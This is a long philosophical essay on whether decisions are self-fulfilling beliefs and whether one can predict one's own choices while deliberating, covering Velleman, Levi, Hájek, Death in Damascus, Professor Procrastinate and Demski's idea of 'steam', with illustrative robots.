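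Clark deals with the cyclist by distinguishing two ways of answering a question about what one will do. A boxer who has never lasted three full rounds against her opponent may conclude from this record that she will go down in the third. If a gambler offers her money to lose, she may think it over and decide that she will go down in the third. Clark calls the first answer "receptive" because the boxer is trying to find out the truth, and the second "directive" because she is trying to create it. The cyclist's directive answer is that he will stop at the bookshop, and his receptive answer is that he doesn't know.

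Clark counts both kinds of answer as beliefs, because with either one the person would be wrong if things turned out otherwise. By this standard, even a hunch is a belief. Bratman could accept that the cyclist has a belief in this weak sense and still deny that he expects to stop, so they disagree partly about how much confidence the word "belief" implies. The worn wheel causes the robot so much trouble because the robot's circuit reads a credence, which requires an exact degree of confidence.

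### Freedom to believe a forecast

Fernandes objects instead that epistemic freedom doesn't explain why we feel free when we decide. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her she will go to bed. She trusts her partner and believes it, and she then goes to bed because she wants to do what she expects to do. She would otherwise have stayed up. Suppose she also knows that this belief is self-fulfilling, and that believing she would take a bath would have been self-fulfilling too. She then has epistemic freedom about what she will do, even though she only believed a forecast. But epistemic freedom was supposed to explain what is special about deciding.

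Velleman can reply that Tamsin's belief isn't a decision, because she didn't form it out of a desire to go to bed. Fernandes's point still holds. Believing the partner and making a decision are equally safe from error, so safety from error can't explain why only the decision feels like a free choice. A defender might say that Tamsin was free because she was entitled to ignore the forecast, whether or not she did. Fernandes answers that someone who knows she can form beliefs only from evidence doesn't have our freedom. The robot that trusts strangers is in much the same position, since it can hold only the credence that the stranger's announcement gives it.

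Fernandes also denies that these agents are justified in forming whichever belief they like. In her example, a variation on one of Rae Langton's, Tamsin's son Carlo is wondering what Santa will bring him. Every year he has received whatever he believed he would get, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believes he will get a toy bear, he will be right, and the same is true of many other toys. Yet he doesn't seem justified in believing it will be a bear, even after he discovers what his mother has been doing. He would have good evidence for the belief once he held it, but he needs evidence before he forms it.

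Velleman had considered this complaint. He thought that rules of evidence exist to help us reach the truth, and he saw no reason for them to forbid a belief that would be true if one formed it. He described the believer as running toward the evidence and not ahead of it. *Intention as Faith* (2010) quotes William James's story of a climber who can escape from a ledge only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap and has no evidence that he can, but his confidence steadies his feet and may make the leap possible. The story shows that it can be wise to believe something before having evidence for it. Velleman and his critics disagree about whether the climber's confidence is also justified in the sense that applies to other beliefs about the future.

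Another difficulty is that people usually can't believe things at will. If a box contained a card of whatever colour you believed it to be, you would be right if you believed it was green, but it is hard to see how you would get yourself to believe it. Fernandes describes a man called Raamy who always does what he expects to do. If he believed that he was going to swim in a river full of crocodiles, he would. But he is so afraid of crocodiles that he can't form the belief, and he knows this. He has epistemic freedom about swimming in the river but doesn't feel free to do it. Velleman therefore has to assume that agents seem able to form these self-fulfilling beliefs. Fernandes argues that this amounts to assuming that they seem able to decide, which leaves epistemic freedom with nothing to explain.

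The comparing robot's ability to form beliefs isn't mysterious, because we know each step by which it gets from the prizes to a credence. But this example tends to support Fernandes. The way the robot compares the prizes explains why it goes left, and it adds little to say that a prediction of going right would also have been accurate. Fernandes prefers accounts based on the work of Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan, in which we seem free partly because we don't yet know what we will decide.

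Most of this concerns how Velleman, Joyce and Ismael explain the feeling of freedom, and a decision could still be a belief if that feeling had some other source. Carlo's case is the exception, because Fernandes thinks we have less reason to call these states beliefs if agents aren't justified in forming them. Clark's directive answers suggest a possible reply, because they can be mistaken, as other beliefs can, without being attempts to follow evidence.

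### Why this belief and not the other

Antill imagines an eccentric millionaire who offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Whether you will be one depends on whether you come to believe it, which depends on how your deliberation ends, so no evidence you have beforehand can settle the question. Velleman thought that people are usually attracted to a self-fulfilling belief by the prospect of making it true. Antill points out that the opposite belief is just as attractive in this respect, because if you conclude that you won't be a millionaire, that belief will also come true.

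Velleman answered that your preferences determine which belief you adopt. You believe that you will be a millionaire because you would like to be one. Your preference isn't evidence, but it doesn't need to be, since whichever belief you adopt will be true.

Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, objects that this confuses acquiring a true belief with believing what is true. The two aims usually go together. To acquire a true belief about the weather, for example, you have to find out what the weather is like. But the aims differ when a belief is self-fulfilling. Suppose you will be a millionaire if you believe you will, and won't be if you believe you won't. You know that whatever you conclude will be true, but this doesn't answer your question of whether you will be a millionaire. If the purpose of believing is to answer such questions, Antill argues, a practical preference can't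 settle what to believe when the evidence doesn't. Some philosophers instead hold that rules of belief are good if they lead us to have true beliefs, and Velleman's position is easier to defend on that view. But Antill notes that in later work with Shah, Velleman himself described the aim of belief as believing a proposition only if it is true.

Antill's dissertation offers a way to keep Velleman's conclusion without treating preferences as tie-breakers. It distinguishes "pragmatic" reasons, which show that it would be good to have a belief, from "optimistic" reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. The comfort of expecting to recover is a pragmatic reason to believe that one will, and the benefit of recovering is an optimistic one. Antill rejects pragmatic reasons for belief. But if an agent sees that an outcome depends on what she concludes, she can use optimistic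 reasons to decide what is to happen, and she then believes that it will happen because she has decided it. Her preference helps her answer the question of what will happen, rather than coming in only after she has found that every answer would be correct.

Whether a self-fulfilling belief is a decision depends on how the agent's preference leads to it. Clark describes someone who badly wants to scold his boss but doesn't intend to, because he needs the job. He knows that he has little self-control, and concludes that he will scold his boss sooner or later. If expecting an outburst also made it harder for him to hold back, his belief would be self-fulfilling, and he would not have formed it without the desire. But he would only have predicted the outburst, because he used his desire as evidence of what he would do. He could have reached the same belief by making a decision if he had weighed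 the satisfaction of scolding his boss against the loss of the job and judged it worthwhile.

The same is true of losing a game, the example from *Prediction and Decision*. A player who predicts that she will lose and one who decides to throw the match end up with "in some sense, the same view" of their future, and if the first player's gloom makes her play badly, both beliefs will also have made themselves true. The second premise of the fatalist argument holds for the gloomy player, who only reported that she would lose, but it fails for the player who threw the match if Velleman is right that her decision was a belief. To tell the two apart, we have to know why each came to believe that she would lose.

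## Whether one can predict a choice while making it

A person who hasn't decided yet may still have some idea of what she will do. Tamsin, while wondering whether to go to bed, might be 70% sure that she will. Some philosophers deny that she can have any such credence while she is deliberating. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, Tamsin's partner can have a credence about what she will do, and Tamsin could have had one herself this morning, but she loses it when she starts to deliberate. This would be a problem for the comparing robot, because its circuit would have no number to read until the robot had finished comparing the prizes.

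Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), calls this the strong thesis. A weaker thesis forbids only credences of 0 and 1, so it would allow Tamsin to be 70% sure but not certain.

The strong thesis fits a common form of decision theory that assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to acts. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, criticised rival theories for assigning probabilities to acts as well. One of his arguments was that no bet could reveal an act's probability.

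### A ticket on one's own order

We can often infer how confident people are from the bets they accept. If Ruth would pay up to 7 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains, her credence in rain is about 0.7. Suppose she is choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth 1 dollar more to her. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 10 dollars if she orders red. If she buys it for 8 dollars and orders red, she makes 2 dollars on the ticket and gives up 1 dollar's worth of enjoyment, so she ends up 1 dollar ahead. At any price below 9 dollars, she gains by buying the ticket and ordering red.

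If that price measured her belief, Ruth would be 90% sure of ordering red, but she was about to order white until the ticket gave her a reason not to. The result also depends on the size of the prize. She would pay up to 1 dollar for a 2-dollar ticket and up to 99 dollars for a 100-dollar ticket, so her credence would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. For a 10-dollar ticket on white, which she wants anyway, she would pay up to the full 10 dollars. She would then be certain of ordering white and also 90% sure of ordering red. According to Spohn, she cares only about her net gain, not the odds, and he thought it absurd to say that people have probabilities for things they control.

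These figures show that the price of the ticket doesn't measure what Ruth believed beforehand, but not that she had no belief. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would destroy his confidence, but he was confident before it was offered. Joyce had also objected to this way of measuring belief, in 2002, and Fernandes agrees that the argument shows only that the usual method fails.

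Rabinowicz points out that the argument also assumes that Ruth will order red if she buys the ticket. If the ticket costs 8.50 and she buys it but then orders white, she loses the 8.50. With these numbers, buying is worthwhile only if she is more than about 94% sure that she would then order red. So she seems to need a credence about her own order to decide what to pay, although the argument was meant to show that she has none.

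One could repair the argument by saying only that the offer changes how likely she is to order red. But then it would also apply to the wine she will order next week, since a ticket on that order would give her a motive too, and Levi accepts that people have credences about their later choices. Rabinowicz suggests that we could measure these with an imaginary bet that Ruth forgets as soon as she makes it. This wouldn't work for an order she is placing now, because she would have no time to forget. He therefore grants that if credences simply were betting rates, Ruth would have none about her present options, and he concludes that they aren't betting rates.

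He also describes an arrangement that could reveal her credence without influencing her. Ruth agrees on a price for the 10-dollar ticket on red with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it, so the agreement gives her no motive to order either wine. If her credence in ordering red is 0.2, the ticket is worth 2 dollars to her. At 3 dollars she would lose a dollar on average by buying, and at 1 dollar she would lose a dollar on average by selling. If she guards against the worse possibility, she will agree only to 2 dollars. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of what the other party will ask, so this is not a practical way to find out what anyone believes.

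*Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that disagreements about the crowding-out thesis are often terminological. The thesis holds if we define credences by what people do, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, but it fails under a trivial extension of his model. Defining the robot's credence in terms of bets would be strange, because the credence is a number in a circuit that we could read without offering the robot any bets.

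### Options one is sure not to take

Levi used bets to reach a different conclusion. Suppose that Ruth does have credences about her order, and that they determine what she will pay. She would pay 10 dollars for the ticket on white, since she can order white and get her money back. Her credence in ordering white must therefore be 1, and she must be certain that she won't order red. But Levi held that an option the agent is certain she won't take is no longer an option. So Ruth has only one option left, as would anyone who had a best option. Principles of rational choice would then never rule anything out, because the inferior options would already have stopped being options.

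Levi preferred to give up the credences. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he makes clear that he doesn't think having them is incoherent. He calls them "a useless epiphenomenon", meaning that they would accompany Ruth's deliberation without contributing to it.

Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, Ruth loses nothing by paying 10 dollars for the ticket if she orders white, but buying it is a bad idea if she might order red. Levi answers that buying the ticket and ordering white is a single option here, and that a deliberating agent has to believe she will carry out whatever she chooses. If Ruth could choose only whether to buy the ticket,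 she would no longer be deliberating about the wine.

Levi seems right that Ruth would pay 10 dollars while she is choosing. But she would pay it because she can also order white, so the price reflects her control over the order rather than how sure she was of it beforehand. Levi nearly concedes this when he says such a betting rate, if it exists, doesn't reveal a degree of belief.

Hájek rejects most of the other steps. Ruth needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about her own rationality is never conclusive. Even if she were, she might need time to work out which choice was rational, and until then she could take any option seriously. If an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once, she would have no need to deliberate, and the thesis should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". Hájek also describes settling a choice between two equally good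 wines by tossing a fair coin. He should have a credence of 1/2 in choosing each, and he still has a choice to make.

His most important objection is that being certain you won't choose an option doesn't make you unable to choose it. If you are certain you will order the white, you are still able to order the red. The red is unavailable only in the sense that your beliefs rule out your ordering it. Similarly, a robot certain it will go left is still able to go right.

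### What a credence about one's own act could be for

Spohn had a simpler argument too. People choose the act they like most, however probable it is, so a probability for the act would have nothing to do in a theory of choice. Joyce agreed that it would be absurd to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it". In a passage that *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes, he answers that we needn't ban such probabilities to prevent this, because they "wash out" of the calculation. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the value of an act A in causal decision theory as:

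U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. P(K) is her credence in K, and u(A, K) is how good A would be if K were true. The probability that she will do A doesn't appear in the formula.

If these credences do no harm, it's hard to see why a deliberator should lose them. As Rabinowicz says, starting to deliberate gives her no new evidence. If Ruth had good reason this morning to think she would order white, she still has it at dinner. She can also use her credence to save effort, by spending less time on options that look unattractive and that she is unlikely to take.

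Losing these credences would also mean losing others. Hájek gives the example of choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether she will worry. He also imagines forming credences about what somebody will choose, based on a lot of evidence about that person's options, tastes and habits, and then discovering that he is that person. It would be odd if the discovery made him lose all those credences.

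Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek demolishes some bad arguments but misses the most plausible version of the thesis. She describes the thesis as the claim that it isn't rational, while deliberating, to take into account predictions about what one is likely to do. This claim concerns how a deliberator uses a prediction, so she could comply with it without giving up the prediction. According to Hájek, Huw Price has made the related suggestion that a deliberator's credences about her options are "muted" and don't guide her decision. That may be true of people but can't be true of belief-enacting agents.

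### Trusting a forecast and still having to decide

The weaker thesis might still be true. Perhaps Tamsin can be 70% sure that she will go to bed while she is still deciding, but can't be certain of it. This idea underlies the account that Fernandes prefers to Velleman's, in which our ignorance of what we will decide helps explain why we seem free. Kapitan held that a deliberating agent believes she is free only if she thinks she doesn't know what she will choose. Levi held that she can recognise something as an option only if her beliefs don't rule it out. An account that combines these conditions doesn't require decisions to be beliefs, and it allows Tamsin any credence that leaves both options possible.

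The two accounts disagree when Tamsin's partner reliably tells her that she will go to bed. On Velleman's account, she can believe her partner and still sensibly deliberate, because she keeps her epistemic freedom. On the ignorance account, if she is convinced that she will go to bed, she can't deliberate about whether to.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi describes people who predict a choice while still making it. In one example, a woman's best friend is confident that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and says, "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is complicated and momentous, and she hasn't made it. She doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. Hieronymi thinks the woman needn't set the forecast aside to decide. As she comes to appreciate the reasons, her trust in the forecast should grow, because her friend evidently knows her well.

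It matters that the woman's certainty comes from her friend. If she had predicted her decision by thinking about the reasons for adopting, an opponent could say that she was certain only because she had made the decision in the process. But she can believe her friend without considering those reasons.

In Hieronymi's other, more fanciful example, a woman who has trouble keeping up her morning walks pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to walk every day at 7:30. One morning she notices the dreary weather and the warm coffee, and decides to stay on the couch. She remains confident that the scientists will somehow change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk", and goes. She never had to lose her confidence in order to decide.

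A defender of the ignorance account could say that neither woman is completely certain. Friends can be wrong and brain implants can fail, so the women's beliefs leave open the possibility of not adopting and not walking. This may be true, but it makes the account less interesting, since a person could be 99.9% sure of her decision and still be ignorant in the required sense. It seems more natural to say that the woman in the first case knows what she will decide but is still ignorant of why, and that she has to see why before she can decide for those reasons.

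Hieronymi observes that a person who predicts that she will go for a walk still has to decide to go. The robot that trusts strangers couldn't be in her position, because once it believes a forecast of its choice, it has nothing left to decide. People can safely trust forecasts of their own decisions because believing a forecast doesn't usually make them do what it predicts.

### Death in Damascus

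In some choices, what a person expects to do affects which option looks better. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed the best-known example in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death has already chosen one of the two cities, using a very reliable prediction of where the man will be, and the man will survive if he is in the other one. If he notices he is leaning towards Aleppo, he has evidence that Death will be there, so Damascus looks safer. But as he starts to favour Damascus, Aleppo looks safer. Rabinowicz uses this case against Spohn, because the man's credences about his own act help to explain why he can't settle on a city.

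Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Suppose that surviving is worth 1, dying is worth 0, and Death's prediction is certain to be right. The man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then also p, and the two options have these values:

Going to Aleppo: 1 − p

Staying in Damascus: p

If he is 90% sure he will go to Aleppo, going there is worth 0.1 and staying is worth 0.9. If he is 90% sure he will stay, the values are reversed. If p is his probability of going, the two values are equal only when 1 − p = p, so p = 1/2.

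A less reliable Death doesn't change this. If the prediction is right 99% of the time, the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), which equals 1/2 only when p is 1/2. But if an unpleasant journey lowers the value of going to Aleppo by 0.2, that value becomes 0.8 − p, and the options are equally good when p is 0.4.

These values come from causal decision theory, which uses the man's present credence about where Death will be because nothing he does now can affect where Death will be. The formula contains no probability for the act, as Joyce said, but the man's credence about Death depends on his credence about himself. Evidential decision theory evaluates each city on the supposition that he goes there, so if Death is perfectly reliable and there are no travel costs, both cities are worth 0, whatever he expects to do.

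Brian Skyrms worked out how a deliberator might reach such a balance. Hájek explains that the agent starts with credences about her options, uses them to calculate how good each option looks, and raises her credence in the ones that look better than her present state of indecision. She then repeats the calculation with the new credences. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes this as a feedback loop and mentions one reason to follow it: a fully rational decision should use all the information one has. The man's inclination is part of that information, because it is evidence about where Death will be.

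Suppose the man changes p by a quarter of the difference between the two values each time. Starting from 0.9, his credence goes to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, and it keeps halving its distance from 1/2. If he changed it by the whole difference, it would jump from 0.9 to 0.1 and back forever. So he can reach the equilibrium only if his adjustments are small enough.

This kind of deliberation can also end in certainty. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if he expects you to take only that box, and nothing if he expects you to also take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes is worth exactly a thousand dollars more than taking only the closed one, however confident you are about what you will do, because the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Your credence that you will take both therefore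 rises to 1.

At an equilibrium of 1/2, the man in Damascus is equally confident that he will stay and that he will go to Aleppo, which doesn't settle where he should go. Frank Arntzenius, who developed Skyrms's idea into a decision theory, treats ending deliberation with these credences as a "mixed decision" to do each thing with probability 1/2. The man could carry it out by tossing a coin. But if Death could also foresee how the coin would land, then once the man saw that the result was Aleppo, he would want to stay in Damascus. So he must stop deliberating before he sees the result, and then act on it.

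The robot with the two doors couldn't carry out a mixed decision with its original circuit, because that circuit always sends it right when its credence is exactly 1/2. It would need a circuit that sent it left with a probability equal to its credence that it will go left. Any credence would then be accurate, so if Death were behind one of the doors, the robot would have to settle on 1/2 by deliberating rather than by looking for an accurate forecast.

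Levi can consistently respond that such predicaments aren't proper decision problems. He says this about Newcomb's problem, where causal decision theory and its rivals disagree only if the agent has probabilities for the predictor's forecasts, which imply probabilities for her own acts. But this response seems implausible for Damascus, because the man has to be somewhere tomorrow and wants to know where, and that counts against the crowding-out thesis.

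### Forecasts that someone reverses

The man in Damascus wants to escape a prediction because it could kill him. Bob, the rebel in Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, just wants to prove predictions wrong. If a machine tells him there is at least a 50% chance that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if it gives him a lower chance, he does. The machine predicts him with 99% accuracy when he doesn't see its forecasts. When he does see them, every number it could show him is misleading. Askell's argument is that three assumptions can't all be true:

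1. One process always predicts accurately what any process will do.
2. Another process always does something other than what it is told it will do.
3. We can run the two together, so that the second receives the first one's predictions about it.

If Bob rebels against the prediction, the prediction is wrong. The reasoning resembles the proof in computer science that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A programmer could also build an agent that acts against proofs about itself.

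One could deny that anybody can always defy a prediction, as people usually deny that a time traveller could kill his own grandfather. Askell thinks this might be defensible when Bob is predicting himself. If he can't help forming an accurate prediction between making up his mind and acting, he never gets the chance to defy it. The denial is much less plausible when someone else makes the prediction. One could also suppose that the machine breaks down whenever anyone tries to show Bob a prediction, but there is no independent reason to expect that. Askell is inclined to accept that nobody can always predict people like Bob, even with complete information about them. She doesn't find this very worrying, since the predictions affect the choices they are about.

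Bob's case also raises a difficulty for Joyce's claim that the probability of an act is never a reason for or against it. If Bob enjoys doing what nobody expects, the fact that people expect him to have the soup is a good reason to have the salad.

The fact that nobody can correctly tell Bob what he will do doesn't show that he is free. We could wire a lamp to switch off whenever a screen reads "on" and to switch on whenever it reads "off". Every forecast on that screen would be wrong, but nobody would call the lamp free. Askell's argument doesn't depend on Bob being undetermined either, because he follows a fixed rule. A second machine with access to the first one's forecast would easily predict what he will do, as long as nobody told him the second forecast.

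If Bob wanted to defy every forecast but never could, we would suspect that something was forcing him. Many people, though, have no wish to defy a forecast. The woman who is thinking about adoption could hear her friend's prediction every morning and still make it come true, and this gives us no reason to think she is less free than Bob.

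## Endorsing an action and merely predicting it

The friend who forecasts the adoption tells the woman what she will do, but not whether adopting a child is a good idea. The woman can judge whether she will adopt from evidence, such as how well her friend has predicted her before, but whether to adopt depends on the reasons for and against it. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), and Stuart Hampshire, in *Freedom of the Individual* (1965), discussed this distinction, and Hieronymi bases *Prediction and Decision* on it.

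The same fact can bear on both whether to do something and whether one will do it. A player who decides to throw a match sees something good about losing, such as a rest before a more important match. A bookmaker who heard her reason might treat it as evidence that she will lose, whereas she used it to decide whether the rest was worth a defeat. A prediction can also bear on the decision. Hieronymi points out that someone might throw a match because she predicts that she would lose it anyway. But the prediction alone doesn't settle whether to throw it, because she also has to care about saving her strength.

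In another version of the story about neuroscientists and a morning walk, Hieronymi imagines that you volunteer for a psychology experiment and the scientists implant a chip that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk around campus at lunchtime, and you believe them. As with the woman on her couch, the prediction isn't enough to make you walk intentionally. For that, the scientists have to make you decide to walk, not just move your legs. When you decide, you will be thinking about the fresh air, or about getting the walk over with, rather than about the evidence that the chip works.

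### The shopping list and the detective's record

Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the list and the detective's record will match. But suppose that both include "butter" and the man has bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in his record, and he can correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine". The shopper's mistake was to buy the wrong thing, so making the same change to his list wouldn't correct it.

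Philosophers call the difference between predicting an action and deciding on it a difference in direction of fit. A prediction, like a record, ought to fit the facts, whereas a decision is like a shopping list, which the facts ought to fit. Hieronymi is tempted by a similar thought, that people who settle whether to do something are committing themselves to changing the world rather than affirming a proposition about themselves. Velleman takes an intention to be a belief about what one will do that also guides what one does, so he needs a single state that resembles both the record and the list.

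Suppose the robot is certain that it will go left and then notices that it is veering right. It could treat its credence as a list to follow and steer back, or treat it as a record to correct and lower it. A sensible designer might have the robot do both, steering back while there is still time and lowering the credence once it has gone through the wrong door.

All three robots move their wheels to match their credences, so each uses its credence as a shopping list. They differ in how they got the list. The comparing robot wrote its own after considering what was worth buying. The robot that trusts strangers got its list from somebody in the street. The record robot uses the detective's record of last week's shopping as this week's list, so if it once bought margarine by mistake, it will keep buying margarine. We therefore can't use direction of fit to determine which robot endorses what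 it is doing, since people can shop from a list even if they think it is foolish.

### When a prediction takes the place of a decision

In *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White describes a friend who has just come into a large sum of money. You ask what he will do with it, and he says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. You suggest that he save it or repair his house. He agrees that either would be better, but says you have missed his point. He says he is only predicting what he will do, and anyone who knows him would predict the same.

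He may well be right about that. But he has the money and must decide what to do with it, and he talks as if there were nothing to decide. If he goes to the track because that is the sort of thing he does, he will be reasoning like the record robot.

Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986, is harder to criticise. An editor invites him to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, although nothing will prevent him from writing it. If he declines, the editor will find a less expert reviewer who will finish on time. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because he could accept and then write the review. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because he wouldn't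 write it if he accepted.

An argument from Berislav Marušić favours accepting. He says that using evidence to settle a question that is up to oneself is "epistemic evasion." On this view, Procrastinate should decide whether to write the review, and by predicting that he won't, he treats the matter as if it were not up to him. David Enoch similarly objects that a man who hears that he ought to save a drowning child is hardly excused by replying, "but I'm not gonna."

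White answers that the timing of the choice matters. The man beside the drowning child can save it now, so his unwillingness doesn't excuse him. Procrastinate is now choosing only whether to accept the review, and he has good reason to doubt that anything he resolves today will last until he has to write it. He can say so and still agree that failing to write it would be entirely his own fault.

Jackson proposes choosing the option with the highest expected value, given how likely one is to do various things later. Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by someone else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. If p is the chance that he would write the review after accepting, accepting is worth 10p and declining is worth 6. He should accept only if p is more than 0.6.

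Marušić objects that this kind of reasoning makes the case for doing something seem weaker just because one is unlikely to do it. White thinks the calculation avoids this mistake. In his example, Green has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He knows that if he goes in, he will probably leave without confessing. If confessing is important enough, he should go in anyway, because even a small chance that he will confess is worth a lot.

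Hieronymi also thinks Procrastinate should decline, unless he can find a way to make himself finish, such as betting money that he will. She thinks it would be irresponsible to accept and simply resolve to try harder. She sees nothing wrong with his making the prediction. His trouble is that he can't count on himself, so he has to plan around his own later decision as if somebody else were going to make it.

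This seems right, and it shows why Procrastinate is better placed than the gambler. Procrastinate uses a prediction about one choice to help him make an earlier one, while the gambler predicts a choice about the money instead of making it.

### Coping with a fault and acquiescing in it

People can also use predictions of their own bad behaviour to excuse it. White describes Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides he may as well reveal it now, while it would make him popular. Another person might want to phone her mother on Mother's Day but send an email instead, because she usually says something cruel when they talk. Both expect to fall short of the best action and choose something that seems better than what they would otherwise do, but she seems to be coping with her fault,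 while he is merely accepting his.

White explains the difference between the two cases by the agents' reasons. The daughter sends an email to avoid hurting her mother, which is also a reason to prefer a kind phone call to a cruel one. Pierre reveals the secret to become popular, which is a reason against the best course of action, keeping quiet. He ought to give up that popularity out of loyalty to his friend, and he can't use it to justify revealing the secret just because he expects to be disloyal later. Under White's "anti-opportunism constraint", when we choose a second-best action because we expect to fail at the best one, we can't justify it by benefits we would have had to give up if we could rely on ourselves.

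The constraint can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose that accepting the review would mean turning down a paid talk, which is worth 3 to him. Accepting and writing the review is still best, at 10, but declining is now worth 6 + 3 = 9. If there is an 80% chance that he would write the review, accepting has an expected value of 8, so he should decline under Jackson's rule. But if he were sure that he would write the review, he would give up the talk to do it. Under White's constraint, he therefore can't count the talk in favour of declining, so declining counts as 6 and he should accept.

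A defender of Jackson could object that Procrastinate then does worse by 1 on average. White would reply that if Procrastinate counted the talk, he would be treating his own unreliability as good luck. This reply is more convincing for Pierre, who betrays a friend, than for a professor who would enjoy giving a talk. It at least explains why we distrust people who predict their own failures when the prediction suits them.

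The constraint allows Pierre to reveal the secret for other reasons. If he expects to let it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm, he may reveal it now to limit the damage. The constraint also permits some odd cases. Patty is trying to give up smoking but keeps an almost full pack of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and keeping the pack would then save her ten dollars. Saving money doesn't conflict with giving up smoking, so she isn't being opportunistic, but she hardly seems to take her attempt seriously. White is unsure whether this calls for a further constraint. Throwing the cigarettes away would make her more likely to succeed, and that may be enough to explain why she should do it.

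### Being too sure that one will act

Procrastinate fails to write reviews because he can't rely on himself, but people also put things off because they are confident they will do them later. In a version of the story by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Procrastinate has to make an unpleasant phone call and would rather play a computer game. If he will make the call this afternoon anyway, he does best to keep playing, but if he will never make it later, he does best to call now, because a few unpleasant minutes would give him a more pleasant year.

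Suppose the call is worth 10 whenever he makes it, and another hour of the game is worth 1. If c is his credence that he will make the call later, waiting is worth 1 + 10c and calling now is worth 10, so he will wait if c is more than 0.9. But if he is just as confident in the afternoon, he will wait again, and he may never call. His belief that he will call is self-defeating because it takes away his reason to call now.

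Researchers in agent foundations call this the procrastination paradox, and it is one of the problems behind Demski's *Steam*, an informal essay that develops an idea from discussions with Sahil Kulshrestha. Steam is something like willpower or interest. A new idea has very little steam and gains more as one starts to plan and then to act. Demski suggests that steam could be a third quantity alongside probability and utility. If a person has a limited supply and must allocate it carefully, he can't keep a plan going just by assuming he will carry it out tomorrow.

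Demski's simplest model of steam is the agent's credence that it will do something. Each time you resist a cookie, you get evidence that you are the sort of person who resists cookies. This model turns steam back into a probability, and the record robot works in roughly this way. The model also seems unlikely to help with procrastination, since Procrastinate put off his call because his credence that he would make it was so high.

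In a slightly more sophisticated model, steam is whatever moves the probabilities of actions. One example is a quantiliser, an agent that starts with probabilities for its actions and can change them only to a limited extent. Suppose the left door is the better one, and the record robot can raise its credence that it will go left to at most double the starting figure. If it has gone left in three of ten runs, it can raise its credence from 0.3 to 0.6, and it goes left. If it has gone left in only two, it can reach only 0.4, so it goes right. The robot's history, the prizes and the steam all affect what it does, and the steam is distinct from both its credence and the value of the prizes.

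Demski also connects steam with self-trust. An agent might be good at puzzles but not believe that it is. It would then avoid puzzles, give up on them quickly, and bet against itself, which for most purposes makes it bad at puzzles. If it noticed this behavior, it would become even more discouraged.

*Believing In* (Salamon, 2024) describes a similar state. At a workshop, Salamon asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". At first she thought they had misunderstood what a belief was, but she later decided they were describing what they believed in. To believe in a bakery is to put time or money into it, or to expect that doing so would be worthwhile. Salamon compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the beliefs don't affect, and believing in something to pledging money to a project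 that needs enough backers to go ahead.

Believing in an outcome doesn't require expecting it. Salamon might believe in finishing a difficult email in three hours while predicting it will take longer, because something usually goes wrong. The three-hour target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence, and a more accurate estimate of ten hours might be less useful. She says she needed about twenty hours of practice at difficult games to learn to try her hardest to win while expecting to lose. A reviewer of *Believing In* suggests that the state is just a prediction that an investment will pay off combined with a public commitment to it. Even if that is right, the combination is different from a credence that the project will succeed.

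This would help the robot with the worn wheel, which had to be overconfident before it would try for the better door. It could believe in going left and steer that way while keeping the accurate credence of 0.4. But its credence would then no longer control its wheels, so it would not be a belief-enacting agent.

### Ranking the outcome as best

An addict can try as hard as he can to find another dose and hate himself for doing so. So we can't tell from how hard an agent tries whether it endorses what it is doing.

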